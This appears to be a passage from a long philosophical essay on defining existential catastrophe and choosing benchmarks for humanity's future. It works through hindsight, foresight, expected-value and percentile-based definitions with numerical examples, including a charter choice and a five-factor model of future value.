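The Prospective View's verdict on slavery depends on what counts as evidence. If all the evidence available to slaveholders counts, including the suffering in front of them, they may have had ample reason to think slavery wrong. Zimmerman's revised view is more lenient because it counts only justified beliefs that people had formed. The reviewer objects by describing a Nazi doctor who experiments on prisoners and honestly believes their misery counts for nothing. On the revised view, the prisoners' right not to be treated this way depends partly on whether the doctor appreciates why their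 suffering matters. The reviewer thinks people have always had such rights and that humanity discovered them.

When Forethought calls this history a moral catastrophe, it is mainly describing a loss of value, not assigning blame, so a benchmark that assumes full moral knowledge is suitable. A benchmark based on the evidence of the time is better for asking whether people could reasonably have done more, and it can still be demanding if they ignored arguments or testimony available to them.

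The charter example shows how much these judgements can differ. Suppose A was right, but an earlier generation committed to B at once because it was 90 per cent confident in B, although its evidence supported only 40 per cent confidence.

| Standard | Value of committing to B | Best available option | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generation's own confidence | 92 | Commit to B, 92 | 0 |
| What its evidence supported | 52 | Wait, then adopt the right draft, 90 | 38 |
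| Hindsight | 20 | Commit to A, 100 | 80 |

A generation that was more than 87.5 per cent confident would have seen no reason to wait, so it would not have recognised its mistake. If we judged it by its own confidence, we would excuse the overconfidence that did the damage. The evidence-based figure of 38 is the fairest measure of how badly it chose, while the figure of 80 is how much was lost as a result.

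### Which probabilities the evaluator should use

A foresight benchmark is only as definite as its probabilities. Greaves compares three kinds that an evaluator could use, and Forethought uses a fourth.

An evaluator's credences are their actual degrees of belief. They are often the easiest to obtain, since we can ask for them, but they can change for bad reasons. Greaves remarks that a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity's future. A benchmark based on that person's credences would then fall too.

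Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has worked it out. It changes when the evidence does and differs between people with different evidence. Greaves suggests we could also consider the evidence of humanity as a whole. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If it doesn't, the benchmark may be a range instead of a number. For example, if the evidence allows any probability between 0.5 and 0.7 for draft A, committing to A is worth from 60 to 76.

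Chances depend on the world, not on anyone's beliefs or evidence. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, then at that level the actual future has always had a chance of 1, which makes those chances useless for a foresight benchmark. But theories about larger-scale things also use chances. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if the laws of physics determine every toss. President Kennedy similarly put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves calls these chances macrotheoretical. They change as events unfold, but not when people merely learn something, and this matters for whether discovering bad news can itself be a catastrophe.

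Deciding which theory should supply the chances is difficult. Chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, so a revolt that looks uncertain to a political scientist might look nearly certain to someone with a detailed account of each rebel's psychology. Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities for this reason.

Chances also fit poorly with the charter example. If the right draft depends on some existing fact, such as what makes people happy, the chance that A is right is already 1 or 0. An agent who chose by these chances would commit to the right draft and reach 100, so the foresight benchmark would equal the hindsight one. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring outcomes with chances while requiring the imagined agent to choose on its own evidence. The agent would then wait, and the benchmark would be 90.

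Forethought borrows its fourth kind of probability from the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. This "pseudo-objective" distribution contains the probabilities that a much better informed observer would assign, such as someone who had watched many civilisations develop and had enormous computing power. The observer still couldn't predict chaotic processes, in which tiny differences lead to very different results. They might know how often dictatorships of a certain kind collapse, but not what the weather will be on a given day a century from now.

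| Kind of probability | When it changes | Whether it differs between evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | When the evaluator's mind changes, for good or bad reasons | Yes |
| Evidential probability | When the evidence changes | Yes, if their evidence differs |
| Macrotheoretical chance | When events make an outcome more or less likely | No, once they agree on a level of description |
| Pseudo-objective probability | When chaotic processes produce results, but not when people learn what the observer already knew | No, once they agree on what the observer knows |

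The limit on predicting chaos removes an odd feature of hindsight benchmarks. Greaves imagines that someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which people are later born. A century later, one result is a permanent totalitarian regime. In hindsight, helping the stranger destroyed most of humanity's future. But not helping could just as easily have led to disaster, and nobody could have predicted which choice would do so.

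The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. Some combination of the trivial things that billions of people could do tomorrow would probably lead, through a long series of coincidences, to an extraordinarily good future. An agent with complete hindsight would choose that combination, so the hindsight benchmark for humanity would resemble the one for the locked safe, with a far longer number. The pseudo-objective observer cannot find the combination either, so a benchmark based on that observer's knowledge measures what humanity could achieve through understanding rather than impossible guesses.

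Forethought uses this distribution to define its percentile benchmark. Because the distribution doesn't belong to any particular person, people with different forecasts can see themselves as disagreeing about the same thing. But nobody alive has the observer's information, so they can only estimate what the observer would think.

The distribution also doesn't show whether humanity made a reasonable choice. If the observer would give draft A a probability of 0.95, the best policy by the observer's standard is to commit to A at once, which is worth 96. Humanity's decision to wait would fall 6 points short, although it was the best decision on the evidence humanity had. The shortfall also depends on how much the observer knows, which the phrase "much better informed" leaves open. If the observer gave A a probability of 0.9, committing to A would be worth 92 and the shortfall would be 2. If the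 observer were certain of A, the shortfall would be 10.

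## Existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value

An evaluator who has settled on a set of probabilities can measure a disaster by comparing the value people should expect after it with the value they should have expected before it. They don't need to ask what the best achievable future is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined existential catastrophe using this comparison, and Greaves has since shown that their definition can mean several things.

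### From extinction to expected value

The simplest definition counts only events that end the existence of our descendants. It is easy to understand, but it gives some disasters the wrong date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano prevents agriculture for decades and everyone dies. By this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. But most of the damage happened when the regime took control, since something would eventually have ended humanity anyway.

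Bostrom's definition gives the right date here, but it gives no clear answer when there is a slight chance of escape, because humanity's potential comes in degrees. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

On this definition, people who enter such a regime and later lose their slight chance of escape suffer two existential catastrophes. The takeover destroys most of the expected value, and losing the chance of escape destroys most of what remained.

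The second verdict depends on how bad life under the regime is. Suppose escape has a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a future worth 100. If the future under the regime is worth 0, losing the chance of escape cuts the expected value from 1 to 0. If it is worth 10, losing that chance cuts the expected value from 10.9 to 10, a loss of about 8 per cent. The loss exceeds half of the remaining expected value only if the future under the regime is worth less than about 1.

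### Existential eucatastrophe

If humanity does escape, the expected value of its future rises again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event an "existential hope". Their clearest past example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. Greaves lists the industrial revolution as another candidate.

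Greaves suggests describing a dictatorship that falls against the odds as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. People were right to fear the takeover, even though its effects turned out much less bad than they had reason to expect.

Greaves also asks whether reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are really different aims. Let S be some development that would make the future much better. Suppose the future is worth 100 with S and 10 without it. The effect of learning what will happen depends on how likely S was:

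| Chance of S | Expected value now | Change if S happens | Change if S does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | +590% | −31% |
| 50% | 55 | +82% | −82% |
| 95% | 95.5 | +5% | −90% |

If S has even odds, its success would be a eucatastrophe and its failure a catastrophe, so making S more likely both reduces risk and increases hope. When S is unlikely or almost certain, only the less likely outcome would be a dramatic change.

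We ordinarily think of catastrophes and eucatastrophes as events, which also separates the two aims. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet might be a eucatastrophe even if never founding one isn't a catastrophe, because only the founding is an event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about a planet where life could have arisen but didn't. Bostrom's definition compares the future with the most optimistic potential, so life's failure to arise would count as a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe.

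Eucatastrophes resemble what other writers call trajectory changes, which are lasting improvements or declines in how history goes, but eucatastrophes are defined by changes in expectations. *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause* explains that it is extremely hard to tell when the long-term future's trajectory has changed, because nobody knows what that future will look like, whereas people can have a much better idea of what they expect.

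### Expected conduct instead of the best conduct

A loss of expected value is measured against the value expected before the event, not against the best achievable future. To calculate it, an evaluator needs a time just before the event and a set of probabilities, which may be their own or objective chances. They don't need to choose an agent whose powers determine what is achievable, because they forecast what everyone will do, including humanity's mistakes.

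Suppose that, in the charter example, humanity is equally likely to wait or to commit to A, and that it is almost certain not to commit to B. If humanity would adopt the right draft 60 per cent of the time after waiting, waiting is worth 61.2. Committing to A is worth 68, so the expected value is

0.5 × 61.2 + 0.5 × 68 = 64.6.

The best policy is worth 90, because it includes choosing well after waiting. Humanity can expect to fall 25.4 short of that by behaving as it usually does. No event has caused this shortfall, and it isn't a catastrophe.

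Suppose instead that humanity was always certain to commit to B. The expected value was then 52 all along, so the commitment loses nothing, although B is 38 points worse than the best policy. On this definition, a civilisation that everyone expects to ruin its future suffers no existential catastrophe when it does so. Comparing an outcome with the forecast shows how much worse an event made things, but measuring wasted opportunities requires the benchmark of the best policy.

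*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value requires assumptions about the future's current expected value. The paper avoids these assumptions by loosely defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation could realistically develop. But applying this definition still requires deciding which paths are realistic, which is partly a question about probabilities.

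### Early objections

When Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper appeared on an online forum in 2015, a reader asked for a past example of an existential catastrophe. Another suggested the eruption of Toba, which they said left about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. The first reader doubted that an event humanity survived could have destroyed most of the expected value, but was persuaded when someone replied that expected value concerns what might still happen. Suppose the eruption gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of extinction, cutting an expected value of 50 to 10. When humanity pulled through, the expected value returned to 50. The eruption would then count as a catastrophe and the recovery as a eucatastrophe.

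A more serious objection concerned bad news. Suppose people think a comet is unlikely to hit the Earth, and then astronomers discover that it almost certainly will. The expected value of the future collapses on the day of the discovery, so the discovery seems to be an existential catastrophe. People could apparently also prevent such catastrophes by not studying the sky.

One of the paper's two authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this result, since these can already be high before anyone knows about the comet. The author suggested that readers who doubt such probabilities exist could imagine an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed. This observer resembles the one behind Forethought's pseudo-objective probabilities.

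Another reader was reluctant to call an event a catastrophe if it only removes a small chance of enormous value. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of one worth 10. The expected value is 109.9. An event that rules out the better future reduces the expected value by 91 per cent, even though that future would almost certainly never have happened. Someone else replied that Bostrom has this kind of case in mind, since humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, and that chance may account for much of the expected value. Still, a catastrophe in this sense can leave the most likely future exactly as it was.

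With more extreme possibilities, the expected value might not exist. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports probabilities for which the expected sum of value in humanity's future is undefined. This happens when extremely good and extremely bad possibilities contribute so much to the average that it doesn't settle on any number. If Wilkinson is right, no event can destroy "a large fraction" of expected value on moral views that add up value without limit. The definition would then need either a limit on how good and bad futures can be or a different way of valuing uncertain prospects. Greaves's definitions allow the second option because they also work with measures other than expected value.

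### Loss in hindsight

Greaves first considers a definition without probabilities: an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, nobody could be sure at the time whether an event was an existential catastrophe, because a takeover that seems permanent, for example, might last only ten years. People could still talk about existential risk in advance, because they could estimate the chance that an event would cause such a loss.

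On this definition, helping a stranger across the road counts as an existential catastrophe if it happens to lead to a permanent dictatorship. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, because nobody could have predicted the result and the definition gives nobody a reason to refuse to help.

Counting only losses that are part of the event itself would exclude the case, but it would also exclude the events the definition is meant to cover. Most of the harm from a permanent dictatorship, or even from extinction, lies in what happens or fails to happen over the following millions of years. The restriction works fairly well for the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, which was a catastrophe partly because of the deaths that were part of it.

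A better repair is to require a reasonably predictable connection between the event and the loss. But then the definition already depends on what someone could have foreseen, and Greaves suggests it may be more natural to use expected value from the start.

### Conditioning, imaging and chances

Saying that an event "brings about" a loss of expected value is still ambiguous. It could mean that the event lowers the evaluator's own expectation over time. Greaves shows that this reading fails if the probabilities are evidential, because if humanity dies out, the evaluator dies too and never becomes more pessimistic. The definition therefore has to compare two sets of probabilities, one of which assumes that the event happens, whether or not anyone would notice it.

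Conditioning is one way to make this comparison. It treats the event as news and asks what to expect on learning that it happens. Let p be the evaluator's probabilities, C the event, V the value of the future, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V; p] − E[V; p(·|C)] > α(E[V; p] − E[V; p(·|X)]).

The left side is the expected loss from C. The bracket on the right is the expected loss from immediate extinction, and C's loss counts as large if it exceeds a fraction α of that. When extinction has value 0, the condition is that C removes more than a fraction α of the expected value.

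Greaves tests this definition with a case called Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent. At first only the regime's inner circle knows this, but then everyone finds out.

Conditioning makes this discovery an existential catastrophe, because it is terrible news. But intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and people only learn about it through the discovery. Greaves thinks someone could reasonably accept the odd verdict, since it wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources. There is probably no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely. But she would prefer a definition that avoids the odd verdict.

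Imaging asks what the event would cause. It takes the probability of each possible world in which the event doesn't happen and moves it to worlds that might have resulted if the event had happened, in proportion to their chances. Writing p<sub>C</sub> for the resulting probabilities, C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V; p] − E[V; p<sub>C</sub>] > α(E[V; p] − E[V; p<sub>X</sub>]).

Greaves takes this method from debates about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if they foresaw that you would leave a smaller prize alone. Leaving the smaller prize is good news about the closed box, but it cannot change what is inside. Similarly, discovering a lock-in is bad news about the regime but doesn't make the regime harder to overthrow.

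For this to work, the evaluator must reason only from causes to effects. When the evaluator supposes that people discover strong evidence of a lock-in, imaging keeps the probability of a lock-in as it was, so most of the probability goes to worlds in which the evidence is misleading and no lock-in happened. Concluding instead that the regime would probably be permanent would mean reasoning backwards from the evidence to its cause.

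The other approach replaces evidential probabilities with macrotheoretical chances, the kind that political science might assign to a revolt. Such chances can change without anyone noticing, so this definition can compare them before and after the event. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the chances at the earlier time, p<sub>2</sub> the chances at the later time, and p<sub>1,X</sub> the earlier chances after imaging on immediate extinction. An existential catastrophe occurs between the two times if

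E[V; p<sub>1</sub>] − E[V; p<sub>2</sub>] > α(E[V; p<sub>1</sub>] − E[V; p<sub>1,X</sub>]).

The extinction term uses the earlier chances because the loss is a fraction of what the future was worth before it.

Some invented numbers show how the three definitions differ. Suppose the expected value of the future was 80 before the takeover. A dictatorship that people can overthrow leads to a future worth 75, and a permanent one leads to a future worth 5. On the public evidence, this regime has a 10 per cent probability of being permanent, so the expected value after the takeover is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 5 = 68.

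| Definition | Loss from "a dictatorship takes over" | Loss from "a permanent dictatorship takes over" | Loss from the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 15% | 94% | 93% |
| Imaging | 15% | 94% | 0% |
| Falling chances | 94% | 94% | 0% |

The first two columns differ for conditioning and imaging because the results of those definitions depend on how the event is described. If the description leaves out the regime's permanence, the takeover looks like a setback from which humanity will probably recover. The definition based on chances gives the same result under either description, because the regime's actual technology determines the chance of escape.

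The definition Greaves finally prefers uses imaging with evidential probabilities and requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The permanence requirement excludes a case where a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering might lower expected value as much as extinction would, but it doesn't lower the value of every later period.

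We can judge permanence in advance too, by asking whether a takeover lowers what people should expect for all later periods. This avoids the problem that the word "permanent" caused in Bostrom's definition.

### The charter example under each definition

Suppose that humanity unexpectedly commits to B, and that the commitment gives no clue about which draft is right. The expected value falls from 64.6 to 52, a loss of about 20 per cent. If people later learn that A was right, the expected value falls from 52 to 20, a further loss of about 62 per cent.

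With a threshold of 50 per cent, conditioning implies that the commitment was not an existential catastrophe but that learning about it was. Imaging implies that neither was. The commitment still lowers expected value by only 20 per cent, and learning that A was right doesn't make A right, so the expected value stays at 52.

The other two definitions give a different answer. If A was right, committing to A would have led to a future worth 100, and waiting would have led to one worth 61.2 in expectation. Since humanity was equally likely to do either, the future would have been worth 80.6 on average without the commitment to B, but is worth 20 with it.

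| | Committing to B | Learning that A was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, if A was right | 75% loss | No loss |
| Conditioning | 20% loss | 62% loss |
| Imaging | 20% loss | No loss |
| Falling chances, if A was right | 75% loss | No loss |

Imaging handles Secret Lock-in well, but here the value of the future falls from 64.6 to 20 without any event counting as a catastrophe. This is reasonable if "catastrophe" should describe how dangerous the commitment was on the evidence available at the time. On that evidence, committing to B was a poor gamble with a 40 per cent chance of a future worth 100. Anyone who wants to say that the commitment ruined the future must use what people learned later.

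If B was right, the same reckless decision counts instead as a eucatastrophe under the hindsight and chance-based definitions. Without the commitment, the future would have been worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 61.2 = 40.6, and with it the future is worth 100.

### Catastrophes that people already know about

Evidential probabilities also cause a problem after the event. Once people's expectations already reflect a takeover, as with the regime of 2010, neither conditioning nor imaging on the takeover lowers those expectations. Greaves's direct reply is to judge the takeover relative to the time it occurred.

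Greaves also replies indirectly, by noting that the same difficulty affects Bayesian accounts of science, where it is called the problem of old evidence. On these accounts, evidence supports a theory by making it more probable. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, so learning about it could not raise the probability of his theory, yet it clearly supports the theory. Greaves reasons that this problem must have some adequate solution, and that a similar one should work for old catastrophes.

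The direct reply gives mixed results for the charter. On the evidence available before the commitment, committing to B lost only 20 per cent of expected value, even if everyone now knows that A was right. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper proposed assessing past expected values with the information available now. A historian would then take into account the later discovery that A was right but set aside the knowledge that humanity chose B, and the loss would be 75 per cent, the same as in hindsight.

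A historian using this method has to decide which later knowledge to include. If they also knew that humanity would have committed to A had it not chosen B, they would compare 100 with 20 and find a loss of 80 per cent. But if they used all their present knowledge, they would find no loss, because they would already know that humanity chose B.

### How large a loss must be

None of these definitions specifies how much value an event must destroy. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She thinks the vagueness is appropriate because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

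The choice matters for the charter. Suppose humanity waits, learns that A is right and is about to choose, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing well. The expected value is 61.2. Adopting B cuts it to 18, a loss of 71 per cent, which is an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. No mistake in the example could count at 90 per cent, because the worst outcome is worth 18 and the best 100.

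Any threshold can also exclude a series of smaller losses that add up to a large one. With a threshold of 50 per cent, three successive events that each destroy 40 per cent of the remaining value would reduce an initial value of 100 to 60, then 36, then 21.6. Together they would destroy about 78 per cent, but none of them would be an existential catastrophe unless all three were treated as a single event. It is therefore safer to report the size of each loss along with the total.

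The formula has a different problem when the future looks barely better than extinction. Suppose there is an even chance of a future worth 100 and one worth −98. The expected value is 1, so at a threshold of 50 per cent, losing a little over half a point would count as an existential catastrophe. If the expected value is negative, the formula fails, because it can count even an improvement as a catastrophe. An event that raises the expected value from −10 to −6 causes a "loss" of −4, which is greater than half of −10. This is one reason Greaves warns that extinction is a useful yardstick only if it would be enormously bad. Otherwise, the definition needs a different unit, such as the gap between a good future and a typical one.

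*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a much lower threshold for deciding what deserves attention. It calls an event a "grand challenge" if the decisions surrounding it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Committing to B would change it by nearly two hundred times that much. The threshold for working on a problem can be far lower than the threshold for calling it an existential catastrophe, because losing 5 per cent of the future could still be worse than almost any ordinary disaster.

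### Why expected value has no predictable drift

The value of the best accessible future can only stay the same or fall over time. Expected value behaves differently, because a rational evaluator has already allowed for every loss they can predict. Suppose the evaluator's values stay fixed and they revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which means conditioning on new evidence. If M<sub>t</sub> is the value they expect at time t, then

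E[M<sub>later</sub>, given the evidence now] = M<sub>now</sub>.

This follows from how averages work. Each piece of evidence that might arrive would lead to a new expected value. The average of these values, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence, equals the present expected value. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the same principle for beliefs, where a high probability of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low probability of strong evidence in the other.

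After humanity commits to B, for example, the expected value is 52. There is a 60 per cent chance that people will learn A was right, which would lower it by 32, and a 40 per cent chance that they will learn B was right, which would raise it by 48. The expected fall (0.6 × 32 = 19.2) equals the expected rise (0.4 × 48 = 19.2), so refusing to find out would keep the expected value at 52 but would not improve it on average. This answers the worry that people could prevent catastrophes by not studying the sky. If they could do something about a comet, not knowing about it would make matters worse.

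The direction of the next change may still be predictable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election and is about to read the result. Their confidence will almost certainly rise by one percentage point. Expecting this rise is rational because there is also a 1 per cent chance that their confidence will fall by 99 points.

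With continuous updating, a small change in one direction may even be certain. Pruss (2023) illustrates this with Hájek's story of a cable technician who will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., with morning and afternoon equally likely. The technician can't arrive at exactly 8, so at some moment after 8 you will still be waiting. You will then have ruled out part of the morning, and an afternoon visit will seem slightly more likely than before. But at any time fixed in advance, such as 10 a.m., your average confidence in an afternoon visit is still one half, because the technician may already have come.

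The result also requires us to keep counting value from the same starting date. If a future worth 100 is spread evenly over a million years, only 50 remains after 500,000 years. This predictable decline is not a loss, because people have already enjoyed the other 50.

### How likely a large loss can be

The absence of drift limits how likely an evaluator can think a large loss is. Suppose value runs from 0 to 1, and the current expected value is 0.5. Let q be the probability that it will ever fall to 0.05, a tenth of its present level. If it does, the expected value at that moment is at most 0.05. If it doesn't, the expected value can never be more than 1. The average must still be 0.5, so

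0.5 ≤ 0.05q + 1 × (1 − q), which gives q ≤ 0.5/0.95, or about 53 per cent.

This is an application of Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) proves a more general form and shows that some process reaches the limit. In this example, that process is a single announcement with a 53 per cent chance of revealing a future worth 0.05 and a 47 per cent chance of revealing a perfect one.

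The limit depends heavily on how optimistic the evaluator already is:

| Expected value now | Greatest chance of ever losing half of it | Greatest chance of ever losing 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 11% |

Someone who expects humanity to achieve 90 per cent of the greatest possible value therefore cannot also think there is a 20 per cent chance that this expectation will one day fall by nine-tenths. The limits apply to falls from today's level, whether they result from one event or many.

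They also require a greatest possible value. In the earlier example with a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 10,000, the expected value has a 99 per cent chance of falling from 109.9 to 10. If the scale has no upper limit, a rational evaluator can be almost certain that most of the expected value will disappear.

### What this implies for reducing risk

People can improve the future in expectation even though expected rises and falls in a forecast always balance. That balance concerns how one forecast changes over time, whereas a decision compares the forecasts for different options. In the charter example, the expected value before the decision is 64.6. Committing to A raises it to 68 and waiting lowers it to 61.2. These changes balance because the forecaster thought both choices equally likely. Someone who can influence the decision should care about the difference of 6.8 between the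 options.

The same is true of work to prevent a disaster. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction and survival would be worth 100, so the expected value is 80. If an unexpected new programme cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the expected value rises to 90. A forecaster who had been certain the programme would happen would have said 90 from the beginning. Their forecast would not have risen when the programme began, even though it would have been just as valuable.

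The programme also makes later changes in the forecast smaller on average. Without it, the expected fall is 0.2 × 80 = 16 and the expected rise is 0.8 × 20 = 16. With it, both are 9. Humanity has less to fear, but it also has less good news to expect because the forecast already includes more of the value.

For this reason, making later catastrophes less likely is not always an improvement. Suppose the future's expected value is 0.5 and humanity permanently locks in a mediocre future worth 0.3. This loses 40 per cent of the expected value, so it isn't an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50 per cent loss. After the lock-in, the expected value can't fall any further, so the risk of a later existential catastrophe is zero. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophes would approve of the lock-in, although it makes the future worse.

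*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does. Let x be the action and b the baseline of wasting the time or money available. If the value after a catastrophe counts as 0, the action's total effect is

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

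The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in the future's value if no catastrophe happens. For the world government that prevents extinction but makes the future 5 per cent less valuable, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5, so the total is −4.

How often the two aims conflict depends on how common such moderate losses are. One commenter discussing *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same argument, suggests that most lasting departures from the best outcomes would leave less than 10 per cent of the value. If so, those departures would themselves count as existential catastrophes, and reducing existential risk would usually be a good guide to raising expected value. *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts more futures between these extremes, partly because groups with different values may divide the universe's resources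 among themselves. If half of the resources went to people who used them as well as possible and the other half produced almost nothing, the future would be worth about half as much as the best one.

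## Using a high percentile of possible futures as the benchmark

Calling a future half as good as the best one means little until we know which future counts as the best. Forethought ranks possible futures from worst to best and picks one very near the top as its benchmark. It does this because the best future that physics allows may be so unlikely that humanity has no realistic chance of reaching it, and because nobody can work out the best policy for a whole civilisation over millions of years.

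### How the definition works

A best feasible future is any future at least as good as the one at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over possible futures. The chance that the future will be that good is about one in ten thousand. On Forethought's scale, such a future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. A future worth more than 0.9 is "near-best", or a eutopia, and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great". Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

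This definition makes all four choices that a benchmark requires. The agent is humanity, including any morally valuable successors. The reference time is now, because the distribution covers everything that could happen from now on. Humanity's later conduct is something to forecast, so good decisions and mistakes both count according to how likely they are. The probabilities in the pseudo-objective distribution are those that a much better informed observer would assign.

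This benchmark doesn't require anyone to find the best policy, but it mixes good choices with good luck. Suppose the locked safe had a three-digit number and its owner could only guess. A guess would succeed one time in a thousand, which is often enough to put the 99.99th percentile at 100. With six digits, a guess would succeed one time in a million, so the percentile would be 0, even though the owner is equally ignorant in both cases.

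In the charter example, suppose again that humanity has an even chance of committing to A at once, and that otherwise it waits and then adopts the right draft 60 per cent of the time. On the public evidence, the chance of committing to A and being right is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent, so the 99.99th percentile of possible futures is worth 100. The best policy is worth only 90, because humanity can't rely on guessing right. The expected value of 64.6 is 35.4 below the percentile benchmark but 25.4 below the best policy, and humanity couldn't expect to recover the extra 10 points by choosing better.

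The benchmark also depends on what humanity is likely to do. If humanity were certain to wait, the 99.99th percentile would be 90, even though humanity would still be free to commit at once. An observer who knew that B was right would also get 90, because committing to A would then yield only 20. But if humanity had a one-in-five-thousand chance of committing to B, the same observer would get 100. The percentile benchmark therefore lies between possibilism and actualism. It gives humanity credit for acting out of character if the chance of a good result exceeds one in ten thousand.

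The benchmark also depends on whose distribution we use. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, takes the 99.99th percentile of "your probability distribution over value". If you think there is a 1 per cent chance that physics allows futures a thousand times as valuable as most people expect, your 99.99th percentile will be one of those futures, and an ordinary good future will be worth about a thousandth of the benchmark. Someone who knew that physics ruled out such futures would set a much lower benchmark.

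### The five-factor model

Forethought argues that a single flaw could remove most of the value of an otherwise wonderful future. For example, a rich, free and peaceful civilisation might mistreat its digital minds, or fill the universe with beings who feel bliss but lack the friendship and achievement that wellbeing might also require. To represent this, Forethought multiplies several factors, each between 0 and 1. The factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

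The main version has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of each factor is 1/2, so the average of their product is (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32, or about 0.031. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

The chance that the product V exceeds some value v has an exact formula. If g = −ln v, then

P(V > v) = 1 − e<sup>−g</sup>(1 + g + g²/2 + g³/6 + g⁴/24).

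Setting this chance to 0.001 gives the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48. The essay calls that the best feasible future in this model, although its own definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. The choice affects how far the average future falls short:

| Cut-off | Value of the benchmark | Average future as a share of it | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 0.28 | 11.2% | 5.0% |
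| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 99.999th percentile | 0.76 | 4.1% | 0.3% |

Moving the benchmark from the 99.9th to the 99.99th percentile lowers the average share only from 6.5 to 4.9 per cent, but it can change a verdict that depends on a threshold. Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view, with a chance of less than 1 per cent as the suggested standard. If the five-factor model described a moral view, that view would be fussy with the 99.99th percentile as the benchmark but not with the 99.9th.

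The risk of extinction also changes the benchmark, because the distribution includes futures in which humanity goes extinct. If humanity survives in 80 per cent of all futures, the best 0.01 per cent of all futures are the best 0.0125 per cent of those in which it survives, and the benchmark barely changes. If humanity survives in only 1 per cent, the benchmark is the 99th percentile of the futures in which it survives, which is 0.28 in this model. A pessimist about survival would therefore think that a typical future in which humanity survives is closer to the best feasible one.

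The model's other assumptions matter more than the cut-off. With ten factors instead of five, the average falls to about 0.001 and the 99.99th percentile to 0.11, so the average future is worth 0.9 per cent of the benchmark. The model provides no way to decide whether "how well people treat digital minds" should count as one factor or three.

The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, because a civilisation wise enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 17 per cent of the benchmark, and 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction. A 5 per cent chance of a future worth −0.5 would cut the average from 0.031 to about 0.005 while leaving the benchmark almost unchanged. The model shows how an average future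 could fall far short of the benchmark, but its percentages are not estimates for our own future.

### How moral views change the size of the shortfall

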